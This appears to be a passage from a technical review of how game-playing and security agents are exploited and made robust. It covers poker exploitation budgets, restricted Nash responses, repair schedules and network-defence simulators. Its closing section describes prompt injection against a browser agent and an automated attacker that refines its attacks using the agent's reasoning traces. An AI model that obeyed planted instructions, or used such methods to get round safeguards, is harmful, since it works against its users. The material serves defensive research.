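| 12 new ones | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

Seeing the history of earlier hands roughly doubled AlphaExploitem's winnings, even against opponents it had never met. An agent trained only in a league, without that history, won about 0.5 per hand against both familiar and new opponents. However, a best response could have won more from the new opponents. AlphaExploitem won 72% of what a best response could have won from the familiar opponents and 60% from the new ones, so some of its skill did not carry over.

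In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the agent won 0.38 per hand against familiar opponents when the history was visible and 0.09 when it was hidden. Against new opponents, it won 0.10 with the history visible and 0.03 with it hidden.

AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even against an equilibrium policy in Leduc. This is weak evidence about its exploitability, though Murgoci and colleagues treat it as a sign that the agent plays soundly against strong opponents. A player who always throws rock also breaks even against the uniform policy in rock-paper-scissors. A better test would be to train a new exploiter against the finished agent over whole matches, so that it could learn to manipulate the agent's memory.

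The test opponents were also nearly all stationary. One of the new Kuhn opponents switched between constant aggression and constant folding, but it did so every 50 hands regardless of what the agent did. Murgoci and colleagues list the lack of a proper evaluation against changing opponents as a limitation. The agent also has room for only a limited number of past hands.

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) had more mixed results with a similar idea. Its agent also plays Leduc and uses a transformer, but it receives running totals of how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in different situations. The agent first learned to predict opponents while playing an equilibrium policy, then learned to exploit them. It was trained toward a pure best response against opponents with an exploitability of at least 0.40, while the training target for less exploitable opponents gave the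 equilibrium policy a weight of up to 35%.

Against 12 new opponents, the agent won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium policy did on the same deals. That is a little under a quarter of what best responses could have gained. About two thirds of the total gain came from one wildly aggressive opponent, and the average over the other 11 was 0.041.

The agent did worse than the equilibrium policy against four of the 12 opponents. Its largest shortfall, 0.171 per hand, came against a player who calls somewhat too often, and Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folds. It had evidently adapted to this opponent, but in the wrong way. It did 0.050 per hand worse against the equilibrium policy than another equilibrium player would have. Caen and colleagues leave opponents who change style during a match to future work.

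Agents built on language models can use the same approach by keeping notes. *SAGE* (2026) describes a game-playing agent that condenses an opponent's behaviour into short guidance. The agent keeps one summary of all past play and another of recent play, with a setting that controls the balance between them. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) applies a similar idea to repeated negotiation. A language model reads the earlier rounds, summarises the opponent's habits and then plays the opponent's part to predict its next move. Retraining the model after every round would need too much data and take too long.

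Memory helps against an exploiter only if the network has learned a better response. A Go program could remember losing its last five games to ring attacks and still misjudge the sixth ring. It would need to have learned how to avoid such fights, which is unlikely if it never faced them in training.

### Feigned habits

An opponent can also exploit an agent that responds to habits by faking a habit. Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors uniformly for ten games and then throws whatever beats the opponent's most frequent throw so far. An opponent who suspects this can throw rock for 20 games and then switch to scissors, which beats the paper the agent is now throwing.

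| Games | Opponent's throw | Agent's throw | Opponent's expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Rock | Uniform | 0 |
| 11–20 | Rock | Paper | −10 |
| 21–40 | Scissors | Paper | 20 |

The agent keeps throwing paper until the opponent has thrown scissors as often as rock, so the opponent ends up 10 points ahead. An opponent who knew when the agent would start responding could switch after game 10 and win the same 10 points by game 20, without losing any points first. If the agent had never adapted, it would have broken even.

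A shorter memory limits the damage. If the agent counts only the last ten throws, it stops throwing paper after five losses. But then ten throws of rock are enough to set up another trap, and if an honest opponent happens to repeat a throw several times, the agent can mistake this for a habit. *SAGE* makes the same compromise between long-term and recent play. No memory length fixes the underlying problem, which is that the agent has moved from a safe policy to an exploitable one based on evidence its opponent controls.

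### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, define safe opponent exploitation as trying to exploit an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) tie the size of a deviation to how much the opponent has already lost by playing badly.

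The simplest version gives the player an allowance $k_t$, which starts at zero. In game $t$ the player may use any policy $\pi_t$ whose exploitability is at most $k_t$. If the opponent then plays $a_t$, the new allowance is

$$k_{t+1}=k_t+u(\pi_t,a_t)-v$$

The payoff $u(\pi_t,a_t)$ is an average over the player's own random choices, so lucky wins don't raise the allowance. The player can fall short of $v$ by at most the exploitability of $\pi_t$, which is no more than $k_t$, so the allowance never becomes negative. The allowance also equals the player's total expected winnings above the value of the game. The player therefore never ends up below that value on average, even if the opponent faked every habit.

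In rock-paper-scissors, this rule never lets the player exploit anyone. The player has to start with uniform play, so even an opponent who always throws rock adds nothing to the allowance.

In the variant where players can give points away with a throw, suppose the opponent throws rock with a gift of 2. The allowance rises to 2, and the player can now throw paper with certainty, which has an exploitability of 1. If the opponent answers with scissors, the allowance falls to 1. A second scissors brings it to zero, and the player returns to uniform play, having lost only the points the opponent gave away. If the opponent keeps throwing rock, the allowance grows and the player can keep throwing paper.

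Poker players make many mistakes that act as gifts, such as folding a hand that can't lose. The calculation is harder in poker because a player sees only part of the opponent's strategy in each hand and has to assume the worst about the rest to keep the guarantee.

### Restricted Nash responses

The allowance sets how much to risk. The player still needs the policy that gains most for that risk. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a method for finding one, called a restricted Nash response. The player imagines an opponent who follows a model $\hat\sigma$ of their observed habits with probability $p$ and otherwise plays whatever hurts the player most. The response is the policy that does best against this opponent:

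$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big[p\,u(\pi,\hat\sigma)+(1-p)\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)\Big]$$

The player ignores the model and plays an equilibrium policy when $p=0$, and trusts it completely and plays a best response when $p=1$. If the model predicts rock every time, rock-paper-scissors has the following solutions.

| Value of $p$ | Probability of rock, paper, scissors | Winnings against constant rock | Exploitability |
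|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

Against constant rock, the middle policy wins two thirds as much as pure paper, with only a third of the exploitability. Throwing paper a third of the time and playing uniformly otherwise is equally exploitable but wins only 1/3 against constant rock. The middle policy does better because it takes probability from scissors, which loses to rock, and leaves the probability of rock unchanged.

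An agent using the middle policy would win about 6.7 points in games 11 to 20 against the opponent who feigned a habit for 20 games, then lose the same amount over the next 20 games, so it would break even instead of losing 10 points. An opponent who switched after game 10 would still profit, but by 3.3 points instead of 10.

According to *Safe Equilibrium* (2022), a restricted Nash response is always the best reply to the model among policies below some limit on exploitability, and for certain values of $p$ it makes the player much less exploitable while losing little profit. Adjusting the exploitability limit during repeated play can keep the player safe overall, as with the allowance.

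### A loss budget tested in poker

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) combines restricted responses with a fixed limit on exploitability. The agent starts with an equilibrium policy and counts the opponent's actions in different situations. It treats an action's frequency as a habit only when the confidence interval lies clearly outside the equilibrium range. It then calculates restricted responses for several values of $p$, computes the exact exploitability of each, and plays one only if its exploitability is within the limit.

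A mistaken model of the opponent can therefore reduce the agent's profit but can't make it exceed the budget. The budget is a weaker guarantee than the allowance because it applies to each hand separately. With a budget of 0.15 chips, a perfectly informed opponent could in principle win up to 1,500 chips over 10,000 hands.

Li and Huang compared the method with several others in Leduc poker, over 800 hands against each of 24 flawed opponents. The gains are averages over the last fifth of the hands, in chips per hand.

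| Method | Gain over equilibrium play | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted responses within a budget of 0.15 | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the model in half of the hands, equilibrium play in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Exact best response, with full knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The budget reduced the gain by less than a tenth compared with mixing in best responses, and cut the worst exploitability by a factor of almost 14. A more cautious agent, which waited for proof that a response made money before committing to it, gained only 0.034.

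Li and Huang also tested an opponent that first displayed a strong habit, then switched to the best response to the strategy the agent had adopted. The budgeted agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 for the same agent without a budget. In 36,000 test hands across three games, the budgeted agent's expected loss never exceeded its computed limit by more than a small numerical tolerance. This result tests the program more than the theory, because the limit holds by definition if the exploitability calculation is correct.

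The main drawback is that the agent is slow to confirm small habits. It needs around a thousand observations to notice that an opponent does something 28% of the time instead of 10%, and 800 hands give it only tens of observations for each type of situation. Li and Huang tested 12 opponents who deviated slightly in many places. The agent responded to one of them within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

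Large mistakes can also go unnoticed if they are rare. In a bigger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.30 chips per hand to a best response, but the agent gained nothing from them in 800 hands. An attacker could presumably benefit from this delay by using an exploit sparingly or mixing it with ordinary play.

The method needs an equilibrium policy to start from and an exact measure of exploitability. In Leduc poker, the measurement takes about three milliseconds. In StarCraft or Go, developers have only the lower bound from a trained exploiter, so a policy that seems to be within its exploitability budget might be far outside it. Jeary and Turrini partly address this by measuring safety against the worst case of the player's own approximate equilibrium instead of the true value of the game, but the player still needs a usable bound on that worst case.

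### Updating parameters against a second exploiter

In games too large for exact calculations, an agent can try to stay safe by continuing to practise against its old training opponents. Shen and How (2022) tested this in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* with agents that update their parameters. In their games, two agents control different joints of one simulated robot, either a swimmer or a four-legged "ant". One is rewarded for moving the robot forward and the other for moving it backward.

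They first trained five policies for each side against one another. They also trained an exploiter against the forward side, whose policies never learned from those games. The forward side then had to adapt to this exploiter using a record of only ten games. It did so by training against a model of the exploiter, which had three aims:

- imitate the exploiter's recorded actions
- stay similar to the five opponents from earlier training
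- keep looking for ways to beat the forward side

While the forward side adapted, a second exploiter trained against it. The second exploiter's rewards show whether adapting to one opponent made the agent more vulnerable to another. In the table, an adaptation score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained directly against the first exploiter, and 0 means it did as well as one trained only against the five old opponents. The scale is reversed for robustness to the second exploiter, so 1 matches training only against the old opponents and 0 matches training directly against the first exploiter.

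| Training during adaptation | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: robustness | Ant: adaptation | Ant: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with all three aims | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Without similarity to old opponents | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Without looking for ways to win | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Without imitating the exploiter | −0.16 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

The full method achieved at least half of the possible adaptation and left the agent about as robust as continued practice against the old opponents did, or slightly less robust. When the agent learned from its losses alone, without the old opponents as a guide, it adapted a little better but became more exploitable than if it had trained directly against the first exploiter.

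These results come from two simulated robots. Shen and How also chose the weights of the three aims by looking at results against both exploiters, which a developer can't do with a future attacker. The robustness scores are relative, so an agent with a score of 1 could still be easy to exploit. The experiment is still unusually relevant because the agent had to adapt to one exploiter and was tested against a second one. It also suggests that a population of training opponents stays useful after release because it helps keep the agent from overreacting to its latest opponent.

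### Repair between sessions

A developer who doesn't want an agent to change unsupervised can update it between sessions. The best-known example is Libratus, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program for no-limit hold'em, which beat four leading professionals in January 2017. Its precomputed strategy covered only some of the possible bet sizes. The professionals tried sizes it didn't cover, and overnight the program computed replies to some of these and added the replies to its strategy.

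Murgoci and colleagues count Libratus among the programs that treat each hand as a separate encounter. Its opponents could therefore learn about it during the day while it learned nothing about them, but some of what they learned was out of date by the next morning.

This kind of repair is hard to manipulate. The opponents' bets determined which gaps Libratus filled, but the new replies approximated equilibrium play rather than exploiting anyone's habits. A player could waste some of the overnight computation by making strange bets, but could not push the program into the kind of one-sided response that the rock player set up.

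Players can keep exploiting a fixed agent's weaknesses if nobody repairs them. In 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, its agent for the team video game Dota 2. Vinyals and colleagues credit it with beating 99.4% of online players, but a few teams reportedly found ways to beat the fixed agent repeatedly. A high average, like AlphaStar's ladder rating, doesn't rule out such weaknesses.

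### What frequent repair is worth

A simple model shows how much repairs could save. Suppose an attacker breaks even while searching for an exploit, needs $m=500$ games to find one, and then wins $c=0.3$ a game. The developer plays $N=10{,}000$ games against this attacker and repairs the policy every $T$ games. If each repair sends the attacker back to the start, the developer's total loss is

$$L=c\,\frac{N}{T}\max(0,\;T-m)$$

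A policy that is never repaired loses 0.3 per game over the last 9,500 games, or 2,850 in total. With repairs every 1,000 games, the attacker profits for 500 games in each period and the total loss is 1,500. With repairs every 400 games, the attacker never finishes a search and the loss is zero.

A repair after deployment does not necessarily wipe out the attacker's progress. In Go, an adversary got past a patch with additional training equal to only about an eighth of what the original attack had taken. Repairs also usually respond to losses, so if the attacker hasn't used an exploit by game 400, the developer may have nothing to fix while the attacker keeps searching.

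Suppose instead that a repair closes only an exploit already in use, and that finding a variant takes 100 games. With repairs every 400 games, the attacker finds the first exploit at game 500 and uses it until game 800. In each later period, the attacker searches for a variant for 100 games and uses it for 300.

| Repair schedule | Loss if every repair restarts the search | Loss if a variant takes 100 games to find |
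|---|---|---|
| Never | 2,850 | 2,850 |
| Every 1,000 games | 1,500 | 2,580 |
| Every 400 games | 0 | 2,160 |

Repairs every 400 games now prevent only about a quarter of the loss instead of all of it. The developer would do better to make each repair cover a whole class of attacks, so that variants take longer to find, or to respond as soon as an exploit appears. If the developer made each repair 50 games after the attacker started winning, the total loss would be about 960, but this would take 64 repairs.

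A developer can detect an exploit that quickly if they track each opponent separately. When a win scores 1 and a loss −1, a drop of 0.3 in the average score per game reaches two standard errors after about 44 games. If only one opponent in a hundred uses the exploit and the developer looks at the overall average, the drop is 0.003 and takes about 444,000 games to detect. An attacker can therefore delay detection by spreading their games over many accounts.

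Fast repairs also leave little time for testing. A patch can weaken ordinary play, as KataGo's hardening did, or create a new weakness. Training a fresh exploiter against every version could take far longer than 50 games. A developer may have to choose between leaving a known exploit open and releasing a version that nobody has properly attacked.

The model also assumes that the attacker has to search by playing the deployed agent. An attacker with a private copy can search without playing any games the developer can see, and then win from the first game. In that case, the unrepaired policy would lose 3,000 games. Repairs would help only until the attacker had a copy of the new version and found a way to beat it.

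## When the deployed game differs from the training game

An exploiter can only find weaknesses that the training environment lets it use. The opponents who attacked KataGo and ROA-Star all played the game those agents had trained for. Outside research, the players, their aims or the rules often differ from those in training. Even an exact equilibrium policy can then lose its minimax guarantee, which requires two players with opposed interests and the same actions and information as in the game the developer solved.

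### Partners who learned another convention

Suppose two players each choose left or right, and both earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. One developer trains a pair of agents that settle on left, and another trains a pair that settle on right. Each pair is in equilibrium, because neither member gains by switching alone. But if an agent from the first pair meets one from the second, both earn nothing.

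| Policy | Earnings if the partner plays left | Earnings if the partner plays right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Left or right with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Training an agent against an exploiter that tries to make it fail would push the agent towards the policy in the last row. That policy guarantees 0.5 with any partner but never earns more, even when the partner wants to cooperate. In traffic, it would mean choosing a side of the road at random.

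Memory helps if the partner's policy is fixed. An agent that copies its partner's last choice earns at least 9 points in ten rounds with a partner who always plays the same side. But if both players copy each other and start on different sides, they swap sides every round and never earn anything.

Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem. Suppose one developer finds the equilibrium policies $\pi_1$ and $\sigma_1$, and another finds $\pi_2$ and $\sigma_2$. The policy $\pi_1$ earns the first player at least $v$ against any opponent, and $\sigma_2$ holds any first player to at most $v$, so

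$$v\le u(\pi_1,\sigma_2)\le v$$

The payoff is exactly $v$, and neither player can gain by deviating, so $\pi_1$ and $\sigma_2$ also form an equilibrium. A developer can therefore train one side without knowing which equilibrium the opponent has found.

In a zero-sum game, the developer also doesn't need to know what the opponent wants, because the guarantee holds whatever the opponent's motives. Suppose instead that a developer models a computer network as a general-sum game in which an attacker always gains more from stealing data than from destroying it. In equilibrium the attacker steals, so the defender concentrates on preventing theft. A real attacker who prefers to destroy data can then do more harm than the model predicts.

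### Choosing an equilibrium together

Players can avoid mismatches if they share a signal. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of strategies and privately tells each player its part. No player gains by deviating from its instruction. In the coordination game, the mediator can toss a coin and tell both players "left" or both "right". Each then earns 1, and neither side is permanently favoured.

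*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) builds this idea into joint PSRO. Ordinary PSRO computes a separate mixture for each player, while joint PSRO computes one distribution over combinations of the players' policies. Each new policy is a best response to what the other players do under that distribution. The method provably converges to an equilibrium in games with any number of players and any mix of interests. But the players still need the shared signal after release, because an agent that tosses its own coin matches a partner trained elsewhere only half the time.

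The choice of equilibrium also affects training. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025), in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, ran a form of PSRO on a bargaining game in which two players divide items they value differently. Training approached equilibrium faster when they used subgame perfect equilibria, which rule out threats a player would have no reason to carry out. A developer still can't tell from this result which equilibrium somebody else's agent has learned.

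### Coalitions among several opponents

With three or more players, an equilibrium policy can lose even if the payoffs add up to zero. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1 point. If everyone tosses a fair coin, all three break even on average, and nobody can gain by deviating alone.

Two of the players can instead agree to show the same side, chosen by a single coin toss. The third player then differs from them in half the games and loses 2 points each time, an average loss of 1 point per game. No policy can reduce this loss, because the third player cannot predict the toss.

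The equilibrium offers no protection against two opponents who agree to work together. A league may never produce such a pair if each exploiter tries to win for itself. To look for this weakness, a developer would have to train an exploiter that controls both opponents and receives their combined winnings.

### New moves and new information

Some versions of rock-paper-scissors have a fourth throw, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. Suppose a developer trains a policy on the ordinary game, then deploys it against opponents who can also throw the well.

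| Opponent always plays | Average gain against equal rock, paper and scissors | Average gain against equal paper, scissors and well |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1/3 |
| Paper | 0 | 0 |
| Scissors | 0 | 0 |
| Well | 1/3 | 0 |

Adding the well to rock-paper-scissors raises the old policy's exploitability from zero to one third. The new equilibrium never plays rock, because the well gets an equal or better result against every throw. No exploiter trained on the three-throw game could have found this problem, however much compute it had.

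Removing some of the opponent's moves is less dangerous. An equilibrium policy earns at least $v$ against every opponent in the larger game, including those limited to the remaining moves. A developer who isn't sure what opponents will be able to do can therefore give them extra actions during training. The policy may then defend against attacks that never occur, and its guaranteed payoff can be lower.

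Extra information can help an opponent as much as extra moves can. An opponent who can predict the program's random number generator wins every game against either policy in the table, even though the rules haven't changed.

Commercial games change often. StarCraft's publisher had introduced three of the ladder's seven maps only a few weeks before AlphaStar's test there. Vinyals and colleagues did not retrain the agent for the new maps and left them out of the test, which the ladder's rules allowed because players had to accept only four maps. The test therefore provides no evidence of how AlphaStar would have played on the new maps.

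### Errors in the simulator

Many agents train in a simulator that only approximates the place where they will work. If the errors are small, an equilibrium policy keeps most of its protection. Let $\hat u$ be the simulated payoff and $\hat v$ the value of the simulated game, and suppose that $\hat u$ is never more than $\tau$ away from the true payoff $u$. An equilibrium policy $\hat\pi$ of the simulated game then satisfies, against any $\sigma$,

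$$u(\hat\pi,\sigma)\;\ge\;\hat u(\hat\pi,\sigma)-\tau\;\ge\;\hat v-\tau\;\ge\;v-2\tau$$

An error of at most $\tau$ in every payoff can shift the game's value by at most $\tau$, and an opponent's best result against the policy by at most $\tau$. A policy that is unexploitable in the simulator therefore has a true exploitability of at most $2\tau$. For example, if the simulator is never off by more than 0.05 points per game, an opponent can win at most 0.1 points more than the value.

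Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, credit the $2\tau$ bound to Karl Tuyls and colleagues and show that some payoff errors don't matter. Checking whether either player could gain by switching requires correct payoffs only for pairs in which at least one policy belongs to the equilibrium mixture, so an error about an unused defence against an unused attack has no effect. In their experiments, the tightest version of this bound was on average a quarter of the original.

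They note that the bound applies whatever causes the errors, including a mistaken model of the network, but they study only errors from sampling and prediction. To use the bound for a real network, a developer would have to know how far the simulator's payoffs are from the real ones. The bound also assumes that every real attack has a counterpart in the simulator. The well has no payoff in a three-throw simulator, so there is no small $\tau$ to put into the formula.

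### Training against disturbances

Developers can also treat uncertainty about the environment as an opponent. An adversary chooses a disturbance $d$ from a permitted set $D$, such as forces on a robot's joints, and its reward is the agent's loss:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{d\in D}\;R(\pi,d)$$

Here $R(\pi,d)$ is the agent's average reward. Real disturbances aren't chosen to make the robot fall over, but a policy that copes with the worst disturbance in $D$ also copes with the others. The game is zero-sum by construction, so minimax reasoning applies again, though only to disturbances in $D$.

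Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) tested this approach on simulated robots in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*. Training against a single adversary did not reliably make policies robust, and new adversaries could exploit the resulting policies badly. The team also trained each policy against several adversaries with different random starting parameters, picking one at random for each run. These policies were more robust and performed better under physical conditions absent from training. They did about as well as policies trained by domain randomization, a standard method that randomly varies the simulator's physical settings.

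A set of permitted forces still has to come from the developer. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, let a language model invent whole environments instead. The model writes both environments and policies as Python programs, and a form of PSRO pits them against each other:

1. Write several variations of the latest policy and keep the one that does best in the newest environment.
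2. Run every stored policy in every stored environment and record its success rate.
3. Compute the mixture of policies with the highest success rate in its worst environment.
4. Write several variations of the latest environment and keep the one in which this mixture does worst.

The team used this on mazes with keys and locked doors, on two-dimensional navigation around obstacles, and on simulated city driving. The environments grew harder, from empty grids to mazes with several locked doors and from empty roads to crowded streets. The model failed when it had to write a policy for the hardest environment directly, so the intermediate environments also served as lessons.

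The latest policy tended to forget earlier environments, while the mixture preserved performance across the whole collection. The team also tested the policies in standard environments not used in training. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averages over two runs of the whole procedure.

| Test environment | Latest policy only | All policies equally | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
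| Large maze with a locked door | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Driving in a new town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The equilibrium mixture did no better than the latest policy in the test mazes, which were much simpler than the ones COvolve had generated. Its lead in the new town is too small to be reliable with two runs. Weighting all policies equally did badly because it kept weak early policies in use, as fictitious play does. None of these test environments was designed to defeat the final mixture, so the scores are weak evidence of what a new exploiter could do.

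Mixing policies can also hide a missing skill. If one policy solves only environment A and another solves only environment B, choosing between them by coin toss succeeds half the time in each. A single policy that distinguished the two environments could succeed every time in both.

Without limits, an environment designer could always win by writing a maze with no exit, which would teach the policy nothing. Sygkounas and colleagues therefore require their designer, a language model, to use handwritten functions that keep each environment solvable. Those functions and the environments the model proposes determine which weaknesses the search can find.

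### Simulated network defence

Defending a computer network is closer to a real contest than most robot tasks, because attackers look for weaknesses and change tactics. Most organisations already use fixed rules to automate some responses, such as isolating an infected machine. Researchers hope to replace these rules with learned policies, and several have trained such policies with double oracle or PSRO. A poster from Frazer-Nash Consultancy (2024) describes an early example from BAE Systems, which mixed several generations of defenders using equilibrium weights and reported lower exploitability in a simulator.

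*CyGym* (2025) introduced a simulator of the same name and a double oracle method for it. The main difficulty is the number of possible actions, since each player can act on many combinations of devices at every step. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, extended the method to networks of up to 10,000 devices by training a second, smaller neural network to pick a few promising devices at each step. With 10,000 devices it picks only four, and the responses can act only on those.

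Ignoring devices makes training feasible but can also make exploiters miss attacks. Lanier and Vorobeychik prove that the value lost by ignoring devices is at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\Delta$ is the worst loss at a single step and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. They set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so the bound is $100\Delta$, but nobody can measure $\Delta$ in a large network.

The evaluation measured computing costs and the players' average payoff per device in equilibrium. At 1,000 devices, the new method scored 0.14 and the older one 0.07, over two runs. This average includes the attacker's payoff as well as the defender's, so a higher figure doesn't show that the network is safer. It also doesn't show what an attacker trained against the finished defender could achieve.

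The later work by Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik fills in PSRO's payoff table with fewer simulations, by simulating only the pairs of policies that seem most likely to affect the equilibrium and predicting the other payoffs. On one of their artificial games, this method reached an exploitability of 0.024 with 256 simulations, while simulating the full table took 784 and reached 0.036. That difference in exploitability could be due to chance. On another game, the full table did clearly better, with 0.045 against 0.082.

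The exploitability figures for the two network simulators cover only fixed pools of six or seven policies per player, so a new attacker from outside the pool could gain more. The players' interests are also not fully opposed, so low exploitability limits what the attacker gains by switching policies but not what the defender loses if the attacker has other aims.

Other researchers have tested defenders against new attackers, though these defenders did not come from a double oracle population. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) tested several network defenders against an unfamiliar attacker trained by reinforcement learning. All of them did significantly worse than against the usual attackers, possibly because the new attacker favoured software vulnerabilities while the usual ones tried all routes about equally. *Trident* (2026) used attackers controlled by language models, which caused large losses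 to four leading defenders in CAGE Challenge 4, a widely used network-defence benchmark, and exposed weaknesses that the usual scripted attackers had not.

These results show that success against scripted attackers is poor evidence of robustness, but they don't show how much double oracle training would help. Measuring that would require training a new attacker against each kind of defender and comparing the results. A similar comparison is still missing for leagues and self-play.

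Even a good result in the simulator would not show that the policy works on a real network. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) notes that developers can't train an agent against live intrusions on a working network, so nearly all the evidence comes from simulators and small test networks. Its authors know of no organisation that uses a defender whose responses were learned by reinforcement learning.

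### Language-model agents and planted instructions

Language-model agents that read web pages and email face a newer kind of opponent, the prompt injection attacker, who hides instructions in that material hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. In October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. Fortune (2025) reported that month that users were already sharing examples of successful attacks.

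OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an exploiter for this setting, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to find attacks on the browser agent. Before committing to an attack, the exploiter can test it in a simulator, which runs the agent on the proposed text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The exploiter uses this record to revise the attack. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI expects its exploiter to have an advantage over them.

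OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, concentrating on the attacks that still work, much as prioritized fictitious self-play does. It released one such version to all Atlas users in December 2025, along with changes to other safeguards. Atlas had already launched, so the update was a repair as well as preparation for the next release.

OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that neither its human testers nor outside reports had identified, and could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. But OpenAI doesn't report how often attacks succeeded before and after retraining, or what a fresh attacker could achieve against the retrained agent, so nobody outside the company can judge how much the training helped.

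The game also has three parties, because the agent has to cooperate with its user while resisting the attacker. An agent that refused to open any email would be safe from malicious messages but useless for handling email. Training has to include ordinary requests as well as attacks, because an agent can also fail by ignoring instructions that its user wanted it to follow.

An exploiter is also limited to practising on the attack routes and tasks that its developers have built into the simulator. In deployment, hidden instructions can arrive through emails, shared documents, calendar invitations or any web page, and each new feature gives attackers another route. OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and plans to keep searching for attacks and releasing new versions.
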